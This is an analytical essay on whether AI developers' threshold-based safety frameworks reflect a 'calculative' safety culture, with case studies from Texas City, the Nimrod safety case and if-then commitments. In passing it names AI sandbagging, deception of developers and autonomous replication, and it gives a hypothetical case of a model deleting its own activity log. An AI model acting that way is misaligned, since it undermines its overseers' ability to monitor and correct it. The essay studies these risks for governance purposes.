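# Threshold-based frontier safety frameworks and the calculative stage of safety culture

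## The safety culture ladder, threshold frameworks and the claim that links them

Safety culture is the shared values, beliefs and working habits that determine how an organisation treats danger in practice. Engineers and regulators in nuclear power, aviation and the oil industry use the term for the parts of safety that rules don't settle, such as whether a junior operator dares to stop a job or whether anyone reads the incident reports before filing them.

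The companies that build the most capable AI models handle the risk of catastrophe largely through published policies called threshold frameworks, which list severe risks, set thresholds for them and tie safeguards to each threshold. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on these frameworks.

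One critical reading of these policies is that they mark a "calculative" safety culture, the third of five stages on the safety culture ladder. Patrick Hudson's 1999 paper *Safety Culture*, which drew on work with oil and gas companies, described the stages as pathological, reactive, calculative, proactive and generative. A calculative organisation runs safety through management systems, data collection and procedures, while a proactive one looks for the next problem and acts before it causes harm. If this reading is right, AI developers manage danger systematically but do not yet anticipate it.

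### The five stages

Hudson divides a culture into four components: what the organisation values, what it believes about the world, how it solves problems, and how its people go about ordinary work. Hudson writes that every organisation above the lowest stage ranks safety high among its values, but that its beliefs drive it when things get difficult, for instance the belief that the next accident is already waiting to happen. A company's declared commitment to safety therefore rules out the lowest stage at most.

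| Stage | How the organisation treats danger | A typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Pathological | Safety gets in the way; the aim is not to get caught | Managers collect only the safety information that the law demands |
| Reactive | It acts once something has gone wrong | Staff rewrite procedures to prevent the accident that has just happened |
| Calculative | It runs safety through systems, data and procedures | Safety staff produce many graphs and statistics, and nobody follows them up |
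| Proactive | It looks for the next problem and acts before harm | Managers walk the site and examine near misses as well as accidents |
| Generative | Safety is part of every job | Workers write the procedures and demand the information they need to prevent problems |

The behaviours come from a longer table that Hudson wrote for the oil and gas industry, extending an earlier scheme by Ron Westrum. In 1999 Hudson reserved the phrase "safety culture" for organisations past the calculative stage, arguing that up to that point it describes only formal and superficial structures. By that definition, a calculative safety culture is a contradiction in terms. The wider usage is more practical. In *Risk and profitability*, a later talk for Australia's workplace safety agency, Hudson counts every stage except the pathological as a culture of safety.

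### From calculative to proactive

Reaching the calculative stage is an achievement. An organisation there has ranked its risks, trained its staff and set aside resources, and Hudson is clear that this makes a big difference to performance. The stage is called calculative because managers use quantitative risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis to justify safety measures and check whether they help.

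The weakness of the calculative stage is its timing. In the talk, Hudson remarks that it "by collecting a lot of data is still inherently reactive, is waiting". Safety data mostly record things that have already happened. The organisation chooses what to count and acts when the count changes, so a danger that nobody thought to count doesn't prompt it to act. The 1999 paper likewise says that calculative organisations use past experience to determine future behaviour.

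In Hudson's table, a company at this stage reports failures to management, but little feedback comes back. It acts on what it knows only after a delay. It has many procedures but few checks on whether anybody uses them. Nobody challenges the targets, and managers believe the company is doing well despite signs that it is not.

Proactive managers, by comparison, look for problems themselves. They find time and money for improvements without waiting for an accident. They also put safety ahead of production, which, Hudson notes, leaves the organisation with conflicting goals. Their searching reflects what Hudson calls chronic unease, the suspicion that a long run without accidents means only that the next event will be of a new kind. He ties the phrase most closely to the generative stage, but proactive managers would seem to need at least some of this unease to go looking for problems.

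Many organisations never take this step. The calculative stage is comfortable, and its structure is easy to define and copy. Success can also undo progress, because when results improve, managers conclude that they have solved the problem and effort declines. Regulators help organisations reach the calculative stage but may then keep them there, because the law tends to require safety departments and management systems that a more advanced organisation would scale back.

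### What a threshold framework contains

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found nine recurring components, though not every framework has all nine. These components reduce to six parts, in roughly the order a developer uses them: listed risks, capability thresholds, tests, safeguards, decision-makers and revision.

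The most common risks on the list are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself. Some developers add autonomous replication (a model copying itself across servers and earning money to keep running), large-scale persuasion, or models that deceive their own developers. How a danger gets onto the list matters for the claim about culture. According to C# Corner's *OpenAI Updates Framework to Tackle AI Risks*, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new and hard to reverse. Dangers that OpenAI understands or measures less well go into separate "research categories". The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* gives autonomous replication and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in tests) as examples. OpenAI had named these dangers but was still developing threat models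 and tests for them. An unlisted hazard, one that the framework does not name or measure at the time, gets less attention than these.

For each listed risk, the developer sets at least one capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a model requires stated safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two, High for capabilities that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and Critical for those that could open unprecedented ones. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Most thresholds are verbal descriptions like these, but METR singles out xAI and the coding company Magic for relying heavily on benchmark scores.

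Developers use tests to judge whether a particular model has crossed a threshold. They can't let a volunteer build a weapon, so evaluators use proxies, such as questions that compare the model with experts or trials that measure how much the model helps a novice. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, quoted by METR, compared an attacker who had full access to the model with one who had the online resources of 2023. Both had funding and up to a year, and neither had specialist training. A test must also draw out everything the model can do, because a careless prompt produces a falsely low score. Since ability can rise quickly between tests, a developer may also set an early-warning level below the threshold and act when a test result reaches it. In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic concedes that it cannot say in much detail beforehand which tests will settle whether a model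 has crossed a threshold, and it puts more weight on written arguments for safety.

There are two main kinds of safeguard. Security measures keep outsiders from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Deployment measures limit what users can get out of it, for example by filtering questions and answers or reserving special access for vetted users. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development, whatever the release plans. Most of the frameworks in METR's comparison also state conditions under which the developer will stop deploying or developing a model. These are if-then commitments, in which the developer takes a stated action if a model reaches a stated capability.

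At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group then reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations. At Anthropic, in-house experts draft a risk report, a periodic published argument about how much risk the company's models pose, and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to approve it, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust must approve it themselves if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that rivals' models pose anyway.

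All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provide for revision, and developers do revise them. Anthropic's changelog lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. The reason for a revision can be as informative as its contents. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was redoing its framework after its Astra model had come near the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Hugging Face, where the breach occurred, is a platform for sharing AI models.

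### From test score to decision

Larkfield, an invented developer, has a framework that lists biological weapons. The threshold is a model that significantly helps novices make such a weapon. Larkfield's proxy test gives forty volunteers without laboratory training a planning task involving harmless microbes. Twenty use only the internet, and the other twenty also use the new model. Biologists mark the plans out of 100. The framework sets the early-warning level at an average gain of 15 points and treats a gain of 30 as reaching the threshold.

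The internet group averages 34 and the model group 55. The gain of 21 is above the early-warning level but below the threshold, so under the framework Larkfield must start building filters and tightening its security. Within a month it must also repeat the test with a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous questions. In the repeat, fresh groups average 34 and 67, a gain of 33. The model has therefore reached the threshold, and Larkfield cannot release it without safeguards. Hired attackers spend two weeks trying to get past the filters and find one way through, which the engineers close. The safety committee recommends release with the filters on, and the chief executive signs off.

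Real decisions follow a similar path but involve more judgement. OpenAI first said that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, then gathered more evidence and ran more tests. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to meet the threshold and that it needed stronger safeguards. The published definition includes finding unknown security flaws and developing ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, and no single score can show whether a model meets it.

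In an extended version of the Larkfield case, an engineer notices during the second test that the model has deleted part of its own activity log, which no task called for. The framework has no entry for this, and the score sheet has no column for it. Someone who had read the whole framework could not predict whether the engineer would mention the deletion to anyone, or whether a manager would hold the release to look into it.

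### The claim and its three versions

Set out as an argument, the claim runs:

1. Threshold frameworks consist of lists, metrics and procedures.
2. Lists, metrics and procedures are the marks of the calculative stage.
3. So a developer that relies on a threshold framework to manage catastrophic risk is at the calculative stage.

The six parts above support the premise about what frameworks contain fairly well. Anthropic's move towards written arguments makes the metrics less strict, but the arguments still go to fixed reviewers on a fixed timetable, every three to six months.

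The similarity of companies' safety frameworks is weak evidence that the companies are at the calculative stage. Hudson observes that calculative organisations all come to look much alike, and METR found the same components at one company after another. But sixteen companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write such policies, and a shared promise would produce similar documents whatever the companies' safety cultures.

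The ladder also fits the frameworks awkwardly. Hudson's calculative organisations learn from their own past, whereas a threshold framework deals with catastrophes that have never happened. OpenAI's original framework, in a passage that METR quotes, described monitoring as a way to "get in front of escalating threats". Writing such a framework takes foresight, and anyone making the claim should acknowledge that. But the developer uses that foresight when it decides which abilities to list. If it does nothing else after that, it measures those abilities and waits for one to cross a threshold, which is close to the waiting Hudson had in mind.

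The weakest part of the argument is the step from the premises to the conclusion. Hudson argues that an organisation cannot skip the calculative stage, because a proactive culture includes the systems typical of a calculative one. A proactive AI developer would also have lists, metrics and procedures, so a framework alone cannot place a company on the ladder. It cannot even show that the company has reached the calculative stage in more than form. As Hudson points out, a regulator can force procedures on an organisation whose people do not yet believe in them, and some governments now require frameworks by law. The argument therefore depends on the word "relies", and so on what a developer does about danger when its framework gives no instruction.

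It helps to separate three versions of the claim, since evidence for one does not carry over to the next.

*The document is calculative.* Anyone can check this claim by reading the framework. It is probably true of most published frameworks, but it is a weak criticism, because even the best-run airline's maintenance schedule is calculative.

*The organisation is calculative.* This claim is about how people behave, so the evidence has to come from decisions, incidents and staff. A single rung is too simple a description, because Hudson and his colleagues distinguished 18 dimensions of culture for personal safety and about ten more for process safety, and an organisation can be on a different rung for each. Hudson suggests picturing a footprint, with the heel in the reactive stage, most of the weight typically in the calculative stage, and the front of the foot in the proactive stage, where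 parts of the organisation are scrambling to get ahead. Calling a developer calculative therefore means that most of its weight is in the calculative stage.

*The organisation is no more than calculative.* This means that none of its practices go beyond the calculative stage. It is the strongest version of the claim and the easiest to refute, because one sustained proactive practice would disprove it. It is also very hard to confirm, because developers disclose only part of their internal work, and an outsider who finds no proactive practice may have missed it.

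Even careful evaluators slip easily from judging the document to judging the organisation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study by the nonprofit SaferAI, includes the criterion that "the company has a strong risk culture" and scores it from the text of the framework. xAI received 50% because its document mentions surveys of employees, and 75% on speak-up culture for a clear statement of whistleblower protections. Those passages are evidence of what xAI wrote, not of whether a worried employee would speak up or what would happen next.

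### Published work near the claim

Nobody appears to have published the full claim that reliance on threshold frameworks places AI developers at the calculative stage, although several works come close.

The closest match to this claim is a footnote in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies. The footnote describes the same progression of cultures but uses the older label "bureaucratic" for the calculative stage. Brundage and colleagues ask auditors to look beyond whether safety policies exist and judge whether the culture actively seeks out hidden faults before they turn into incidents. One reason, given in the main text, is that an audit can be right about the item it examined and still wrong about the company's overall risk. But they do not assign any developer to a rung or treat frameworks as a sign of one.

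The idea that a safety case should cover the organisation as well as the technology is a little older. *Affirmative safety* (2024) suggested that developers of high-risk AI might have to provide evidence of their safety culture, or score well enough in independent assessments of it, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's reviews of nuclear facilities. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from past disasters, is warier, and cautions against treating safety culture as a component that a company can install. It argues that culture determines which actions people regard as available and legitimate, such as a junior pilot overruling a senior one, but performs no safety actions itself. This caution implies that publishing a framework does not create a culture, which supports half of the claim. It does not support the other half, that a framework reveals one.

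### The four tests

If the documents cannot establish where a developer stands, it has to be judged by its conduct. Hudson has little faith in culture surveys, because people know which answers to give. He gives the example of an aircraft engineer working alone at three in the morning. He says he could not necessarily predict what the engineer will do from a questionnaire about the engineer's values and attitudes, but he could infer those values and attitudes pretty accurately by watching the engineer work.

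This reference applies this approach to AI developers using four tests of its own. Each has a basis in Hudson's descriptions, but nobody has validated them.

1. **Did the organisation look beyond its list?** Hudson's mature organisations search for problems in advance of incidents, and their managers go and find things out for themselves. A developer passes if its people investigated an unlisted hazard on their own initiative.
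2. **Did it act before a rule required it?** In a proactive organisation the time and money for improvements are there before the accident. A rule, for this purpose, is either a law or a threshold in the developer's own framework. Adding a safeguard after a model crosses the threshold is compliance. Adding it while the result is still in doubt passes, unless the framework already demanded it at an early-warning level.
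3. **Did it respond to weak signals?** A weak signal is an early, ambiguous sign of trouble, such as an odd log entry or a tester's unease. The test follows from chronic unease and from its opposite, the calculative manager's belief that all is well. Receiving the signal is not enough; somebody has to look into it or change something.
4. **Did it learn without first being harmed?** Reactive organisations rewrite their procedures after accidents. Proactive ones also study near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Harm to users or outsiders counts as harm here, even where the developer itself came through unscathed.

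The tests distinguish calculative organisations from proactive ones and cannot identify a generative organisation. They also overlap, so one decision may pass two or three of them. Two errors are likely when applying them. The first is hindsight, which makes weak signals look stronger than they were, so the fair comparison is with what staff could see at the time. The second is to credit a cautious act that had a motive unrelated to safety. For example, a company does not pass any of the tests by delaying a release because it is short of computing power.

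Larkfield passes the weak-signal test if a manager holds the release until somebody has explained the missing log entries. It fails if the engineer's note is just added to a monthly count of anomalies and the count looks normal. A single pass shows one proactive practice, which is enough to count against the strongest version of the claim if the practice lasts. Only a pattern across many cases can show which stage of the ladder an organization mostly occupies.

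## How earlier industries showed the limits of the calculative stage

The safety culture ladder comes from the oil industry of the 1990s, where companies had built the systems that mark the calculative stage and some wanted to know what came next. It drew on a typology by the American sociologist Ron Westrum, who sorted organisations by how they handle information. In a pathological organisation, people hide information and managers punish whoever brings bad news. A bureaucratic organisation tolerates people who bring bad news but may ignore what they say, and each department looks after only its own area. A generative organisation trains people to speak up and responds to failures by inquiring into them.

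Hudson and colleagues renamed the bureaucratic type "calculative" and added the reactive and proactive stages. According to *Maturity Models and Safety Culture*, a 2018 review by Goncalves Filho and Waterson, the additions allowed finer distinctions and used terms familiar to people in industry.

### From Piper Alpha to the stage descriptions

According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* (2017), Hudson began working on safety after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, which killed 167 men on a North Sea oil platform. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, wanted operators to manage safety systematically and to prove it in a safety case, a documented argument that the operator knows its hazards and controls them. Regulators had already asked for safety cases after the chemical accidents at Flixborough in 1974 and Seveso in 1976, but, as Hudson recalls in *Safety Management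 and Safety Culture*, companies wrote them and then left them unused. Auditors of that period counted fire extinguishers to check that there were as many as the law required. Cullen wanted companies to keep the new safety cases up to date, but consultants soon offered to write them so that a company's own staff could go back to productive work.

Shell's system had four steps: identify the hazards, assess them, manage them, and plan how to recover when a control fails. Staff kept a shared register of hazards, which included gas releases, military aircraft crashing onto a plant, and hippo attacks. They then placed each hazard on a grid according to its possible harm, from no injury to several deaths, and its likelihood. They judged likelihood from history, on a scale from events never heard of in the industry to events that happened several times a year at one site. On this grid, a hazard that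 could kill many people but had never done so rated only medium.

Some people involved argued that a company with adequate controls would not need the recovery step. Hudson told them that this view was dangerous, and later saw it as a sign of a culture that was calculative at best.

Injury rates in the industry fell after 1989, when the management systems began to take effect, but Hudson is cautious about attributing the fall to them. At one company, a considerable part of it came from moving injured people to restricted duties so that their injuries no longer counted as lost time, which made the recorded rate improve more than safety did.

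*Implementing a safety culture in a major multi-national* (Hudson, 2007) reports that the company itself proposed going further after the success of its management systems had raised expectations. That required a description of what lay beyond those systems. In a study published in 2006, Dianne Parker, Matthew Lawrie and Hudson held semi-structured interviews with 26 experienced oil and gas executives. They asked how organisations at each of the five stages would behave on 18 aspects of safety, from audits and contractor management to whom managers blame for accidents, and wrote the stage descriptions from the answers. The descriptions therefore reflect what senior people in one industry believed about good and bad companies, and the study did not compare the accident records of companies at different stages.

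### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a distillation tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through an old vent stack that opened into the air, and the vapour exploded. The blast killed 15 contractors in or near temporary offices close to the stack and injured about 180 other people.

The refinery's managers tracked the rate of injuries to individual workers. In 2004 that rate was the lowest in the site's history and about a third of the refinery average, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's 2007 report on the explosion. But injury rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and strains. They reveal very little about process hazards, which are the fires, explosions and toxic releases that occur when a plant loses control of its materials. An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker concluded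 that relying on injury rates had significantly hindered BP's perception of those hazards.

Managers could have counted many other warning signs. The same stack had released flammable material in eight earlier serious incidents, and the liquid had risen too high during most start-ups of the tower. Managers did not investigate the abnormal start-ups as near misses.

Many people at the site knew it was dangerous. Twenty-three workers had died there in the 30 years before the explosion, three of them in 2004, the year of the record injury rate. Late that year the site's manager commissioned a survey, in which workers expressed exceptional fear of a catastrophe. In its safety plan for 2005, the refinery warned that the site was likely to kill someone within 12 to 18 months.

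The survey makes it harder to assign the refinery to a stage. A manager who seeks out bad news is behaving proactively, at least in that respect. Meanwhile, BP's leaders were asking for a further 25 per cent cut to the budget of a plant in disrepair, and that behaviour belongs well below the calculative stage. The injury programme is the part of the refinery's safety work that best fits the calculative description, and it seems to have reassured people about a danger it did not measure.

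### The Nimrod safety case, 2001 to 2006

The failure at Texas City came largely from measuring the wrong thing. The organisations responsible for the Nimrod, a British surveillance aircraft, had a document that covered the right subject, but they got its contents wrong. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 men on board died. Fuel had most probably reached a very hot air pipe low in the fuselage, a risk created by design changes made decades earlier.

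The Ministry of Defence had commissioned a safety case for the Nimrod, which the manufacturer, BAE Systems, largely prepared between 2001 and 2005. The engineers divided the aircraft into zones, listed the hazards in each and rated them for severity and likelihood. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, wrote in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that this was the best opportunity to find the flaw. The safety case listed a fire hazard in the relevant part of the aircraft, but the assessors got the facts wrong and rated a fire there as improbable. BAE Systems presented the task as complete while about 40 per cent of the hazards were still open and about 30 per cent were unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without having read the reports.

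Haddon-Cave traced the carelessness to a shared assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believe this have no reason to expect to find problems, so they treat the analysis as paperwork. Yet there had been warnings. Maintenance crews were used to fuel leaks in the ageing fleet, and in November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave considered the burst duct a wake-up call that the responsible organisations missed.

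Cullen proposed the safety case to remedy the weaknesses that Piper Alpha had exposed. Within two decades it had become a formality in another industry, where having to produce one did not make its authors curious about the risks.

### Poor systems or the limits of systems

Another explanation for both disasters is that the systems were bad. A competent calculative organisation would have measured process hazards at Texas City, and a competent engineer would have got the Nimrod's pipework right. Many of the reforms followed this view. The American Petroleum Institute published a standard for process safety indicators in 2010, and Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, easier to understand and written in-house.

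These reforms were sensible, and they show that safety can improve a good deal within the calculative stage. They do less to address hazards that nobody has listed yet. An indicator for overfilled towers, for example, came only after a tower had overflowed. At both organisations, somebody already had the missing information, and a better form would have helped only if the people receiving it had been willing to act on it.

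Hudson's example of the alternative is a deep well called Blackbeard West, which he describes in *Safety Culture and Leadership*. ExxonMobil's drillers asked to stop about 2,000 feet short of a 32,000-foot target because they felt that going deeper was too dangerous, but the geologists wanted to continue. The question went up to the chief executive, Rex Tillerson, who stopped the well after the company had spent $170 million on it. The drillers' unease had reached someone with the power to act on it, although nobody can know whether the well would have blown out. This kind of uncertainty is a persistent difficulty in giving credit for precautions.

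### Whether the ladder measures anything

Researchers have not proven that organisations on higher rungs have fewer accidents. Hudson's 1999 paper contains a curve in which accidents fall as culture matures, but no data behind it. Steijn, van der Beek and Groeneweg (2024) write in *Building bridges between safety culture science and practice* that researchers have not settled whether safety culture and safety performance are related at all. They cite a large 2022 review of safety interventions that could not include any studies of safety culture because none met its standards for study design.

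Their interviews with eleven Dutch specialists, six consultants and five scientists, suggest why the evidence is so thin. The consultants diagnosed a culture and tried to change it, while the scientists only described it. No one in either group reported measuring the effect afterward. In a few cases the client had not asked for a follow-up or would not pay for one.

The tools that place organisations on a rung have also had little testing. Goncalves Filho and Waterson examined 41 publications on maturity models, the general name for ladders like Hudson's, for evidence of reliability (whether a tool gives consistent results) and validity (whether it measures what it is supposed to measure). Eighteen reported neither, and only one reported reliability together with all four kinds of validity the reviewers looked for. Thirty-three of the publications were mainly about building or adapting a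 model, while four were mainly about applying one.

The situation has improved only a little since then. In *Safety culture maturity models in occupational safety and health*, Curti, Gallo and colleagues reviewed 17 studies published between 2021 and early 2024. Twelve of the studies developed a new or adapted model, and six of these models were based on Hudson's. The developers tested five of the twelve models for reliability and validated two.

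Evidence that organisations move through the stages in order is weaker still. The industry group HPOG advises companies that skipping a stage is difficult or impossible. Hudson argues for this by saying that a proactive culture includes calculative systems, but that concerns what the stages mean and doesn't establish that an organisation must first spend years with the systems and without the curiosity. A young company might develop both together, and Hudson reports that Shell found its approach much easier to set up in new ventures than in existing businesses. The safety researcher Andrew Hale, whom Goncalves Filho and Waterson quote, complained in 2006 that almost nothing was known about whether or how companies can move up the scale, and called for studies that follow companies over time.

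Organisations can also move back down the stages. Hudson himself compares organisational culture to snakes and ladders, as Safe Work Australia notes. Goncalves Filho and Waterson go further, objecting that maturity models suggest steady progress towards an ideal state, whereas employees' beliefs about safety can strengthen, fade and relapse over short periods.

There is better evidence that one company can stand on several rungs at once, and it fits Texas City, where attention to personal injuries was well ahead of attention to process hazards. The National Academies' *Strengthening the Safety Culture of the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry* notes that explorers and production staff at the same oil company may approach risk differently, and that the culture on a rig may depend more on the contractor that owns it than on the oil company that hired it. It also reports that research consistently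 finds senior executives rate their organisation's safety culture more highly than middle managers and frontline staff do, which is a problem for a ladder whose descriptions came from executives.

Its developers have since tried to correct for such overrating by changing the scoring to ask people for both their current culture and the one they aspire to (Hudson and Hudson, 2021, *Safety Culture Stories*).

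Defenders of the ladder reply more broadly that measurement was never its main purpose. Shell's toolkit includes a card-sorting exercise in which staff pick the descriptions that match their workplace, and Steijn and colleagues note that it was not originally meant for assessment. Goncalves Filho and Waterson similarly suggest that maturity models may work better for developing an organisation than for measuring one, because the discussion can matter more than the score. They also warn that companies may manipulate the results once somebody starts ranking them.

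The reply is reasonable, but accepting it limits how outsiders can use the ladder. If the ladder is a discussion tool, people inside the organisation have to hold the discussion. Nobody can run a card sort on a company from its published documents, so an outsider who calls a company "calculative" has no tested scale to rely on.

### What carries over to AI developers

The lesson of Texas City that carries over most directly is that a good result on one hazard is no evidence about another, and can do harm if it makes managers feel safe. An AI developer could reduce the rate at which its model answers dangerous questions without learning anything about what the model does when it works unsupervised on a company's servers. *Unsafe at any AUC* makes the related engineering point that benchmark scores and resistance to manipulated inputs are properties of a component, and that accidents can happen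 even when every component meets its specification.

The assumption that 30 years of flying showed the Nimrod was safe undermined its safety case. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes a similar inference at Boeing, which argued to regulators that a subsystem's performance in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for using it in the 737 MAX-8. The subsystem was different in the airliner, and fatal accidents followed. A developer that treats a new model as safe because the previous one caused no trouble is reasoning in the same way. Its case is weaker than the Nimrod's, because a new model has no comparable record and may have abilities that its predecessor lacked.

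AI developers have no comparable accident record to draw on. Shell's staff could judge likelihood by asking what had happened before, and even then unprecedented disasters got a modest rating on their grid. Most of the catastrophes on AI developers' lists would fall in the grid's column for events that nobody in the industry has heard of. Researchers also cannot check whether AI companies with better safety cultures have fewer such catastrophes. Developers and researchers therefore have to rely more on near misses than their counterparts in oil or aviation do, although AI has fewer of them and less agreement about what counts as one.

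Refinery workers also had a personal reason to speak up, because they worked next to the tower. AI staff share most of the risk with everyone else, so fear for their own safety probably gives them less reason to raise concerns.

Evidence about AI developers is also harder to get. The public learned what people at Texas City and in the Nimrod programme had known because official investigators questioned staff and read internal documents after the deaths. Outsiders studying an AI developer depend mainly on what the company publishes and what employees disclose.

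## If-then commitments, from the 2023 proposal to Anthropic's 2026 revision

Regulators in the oil industry and in aviation have mostly written safety rules after fatal accidents, once an inquiry has found the cause. The people who designed threshold frameworks wanted rules in place before the first AI catastrophe, and their main device was the if-then commitment. It is the most forward-looking part of a framework, so it is the hardest part to reconcile with the claim that frameworks are calculative.

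### The case for deciding in advance

METR, then called ARC Evals, described the general idea a week after Anthropic published its first policy. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposes that a developer state which dangerous abilities it can handle with its current protections, and at what point it would have to stop building more capable models until those protections improved.

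One of METR's examples is a model that can coach someone through making a biological weapon. Its developer would have to make sure no user, inside or outside the company, could get that help and nobody could steal the model's weights. If the developer couldn't block the help, it would have to keep the model out of use, even internally. If it couldn't protect the weights, it would have to secure them as well as possible and build no more models with that ability until its security was adequate. For abilities that might cause human extinction, METR suggested that a policy could commit the developer to an indefinite pause.

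If-then commitments were attractive partly for political reasons. In 2023 some people wanted a moratorium on AI development and others thought it far too early to worry, and METR hoped that both groups could accept the same rule. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped to develop the idea, explained in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) why they could do so without agreeing on when dangerous models would arrive. People who expect such models soon will expect the commitment to produce strong safeguards soon, while people who never expect them will think it requires little more than running some tests.

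They do have to agree on what would count as evidence. Karnofsky tried to make the trigger precise, using the example of a model that gives a malicious person a substantial chance, such as more than 10 per cent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The imagined person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. In practice, most tests set the model an easier task, such as answering questions about biology. Failing an easy test is good evidence that a model isn't dangerous, but passing one is much weaker evidence that it is. This leaves a wide range of capability in which it's unclear whether a model is dangerous. Karnofsky proposed a buffer to deal with this, on the same principle as an early-warning level.

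Both METR and Karnofsky saw company promises as a trial run for regulation. In Karnofsky's timetable, companies and others would first experiment for a year or two. Standards bodies and auditors would then play a larger role, and lawmakers would turn the practices that worked into law. He did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities in the long run.

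METR also considered what would happen if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued. It proposed a flexibility clause that would let a developer continue if it believed that its rivals' progress posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them. A developer invoking the clause would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that it was doing so and that its own work was no longer safe.

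### Anticipatory governance or rule-following

A defender of if-then commitments could describe them as anticipatory governance. David Guston, an American political scientist who developed the concept in work on nanotechnology, uses the term for a society's broad capacity to manage an emerging technology while it is still manageable. He includes three elements. Foresight means exploring several plausible futures without relying on any one of them. Public engagement means including lay citizens as well as experts in early discussions. Integration means having social scientists and ethicists work alongside laboratory researchers, so that questions about consequences can change the research while it is under way.

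If-then commitments reflect some foresight. METR described the dangers of biological weapons and self-replicating models before models could do much in either area. But each entry on the list covers only one kind of future, and Karnofsky concedes that risks nobody has thought of yet may be more important than the listed ones. His partial answer is that some safeguards work against many dangers. Strong security for model weights, for example, would probably help against unlisted threats.

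The public has had almost no involvement. Nobody seems to have asked a panel of citizens, for example, how much risk of a man-made pandemic they would accept in return for better software. The companies that made safety promises in Seoul in 2024 agreed to define their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments as appropriate. METR wanted outsiders to be able to criticise each policy. Experts have done so, and Anthropic has clarified its wording after readers pointed out ambiguities, but these comments came after the policies were written.

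Integration is harder to judge. The commitments did change research. Anthropic (2026) credits its policy with pushing the company to develop more accurate filters for dangerous questions and answers, which it needed to meet its own standard. But for Guston, integration means bringing other disciplines and outside concerns into the laboratory, and Anthropic's researchers were mostly responding to requirements the company had written. If-then commitments therefore satisfy part of Guston's description, mainly the part that a company can carry out by itself.

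A less flattering description is that the foresight happens once, when the authors write the list, and that from then on the staff's attention goes to whether a trigger has been met. Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy gives some support to this. According to the version history that Anthropic (2026) keeps, the review, published in October 2024, found four shortfalls:

- The company had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
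- Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason step by step.
- Tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish the safety buffer that the policy required.
- Staff had replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy with ones they considered better, although an ambiguous passage might have required them to amend the policy as well.

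Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the testing interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

Each item compares what staff did with what the text required, and none concerns a danger the text had left out. This is weak evidence of a calculative culture at the company, since a compliance review exists to check compliance and staff may have discussed unlisted hazards elsewhere. The replaced tests are evidence against one, because the staff involved cared more about measuring well than about following the wording.

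In March 2025, Anthropic also added to its list a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It promised to reconsider its thresholds whenever it moved up to a new set of safeguards. This makes foresight a recurring task, but because the existing thresholds determine when Anthropic moves up, a hazard outside the list would not trigger a review.

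Fixing triggers early guards against people getting used to danger. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks what triggers a sensible person would have written in 2020. One would have been an AI that shows apparent deception or pretends to share its developers' aims. The post argues that models have since done so and that developers should therefore pause now. Nobody made that promise in 2020, and apparent deception would be a poor trigger because a contrived laboratory demonstration could set it off. But the exercise shows how a result that would once have alarmed people can become routine by the time it arrives.

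Both descriptions of if-then commitments are accurate at different times, because writing the commitments takes foresight but applying them can take very little. A developer goes beyond rule-following if it keeps revisiting its commitments without waiting for a trigger, but not if it consults them only at test time. The commitments will miss some dangers either way. Karnofsky thinks that risks which build up through many small incidents may be too hard to prepare for, and that the best response may be to notice them and react. An organisation can only do that if somebody is watching for things the commitments don't mention.

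### The dispute of October 2023

Siméon Campos, the founder of SaferAI, objected within weeks of METR's proposal. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), he called the policies a nice attempt at committing to specific practices, but argued that they lacked core parts of basic risk management, understated the danger, and let companies oversell and underdeliver. He expected them to do harm by default. He wanted developers to start from established risk management methods and fit the detailed work on thresholds and tests into them.

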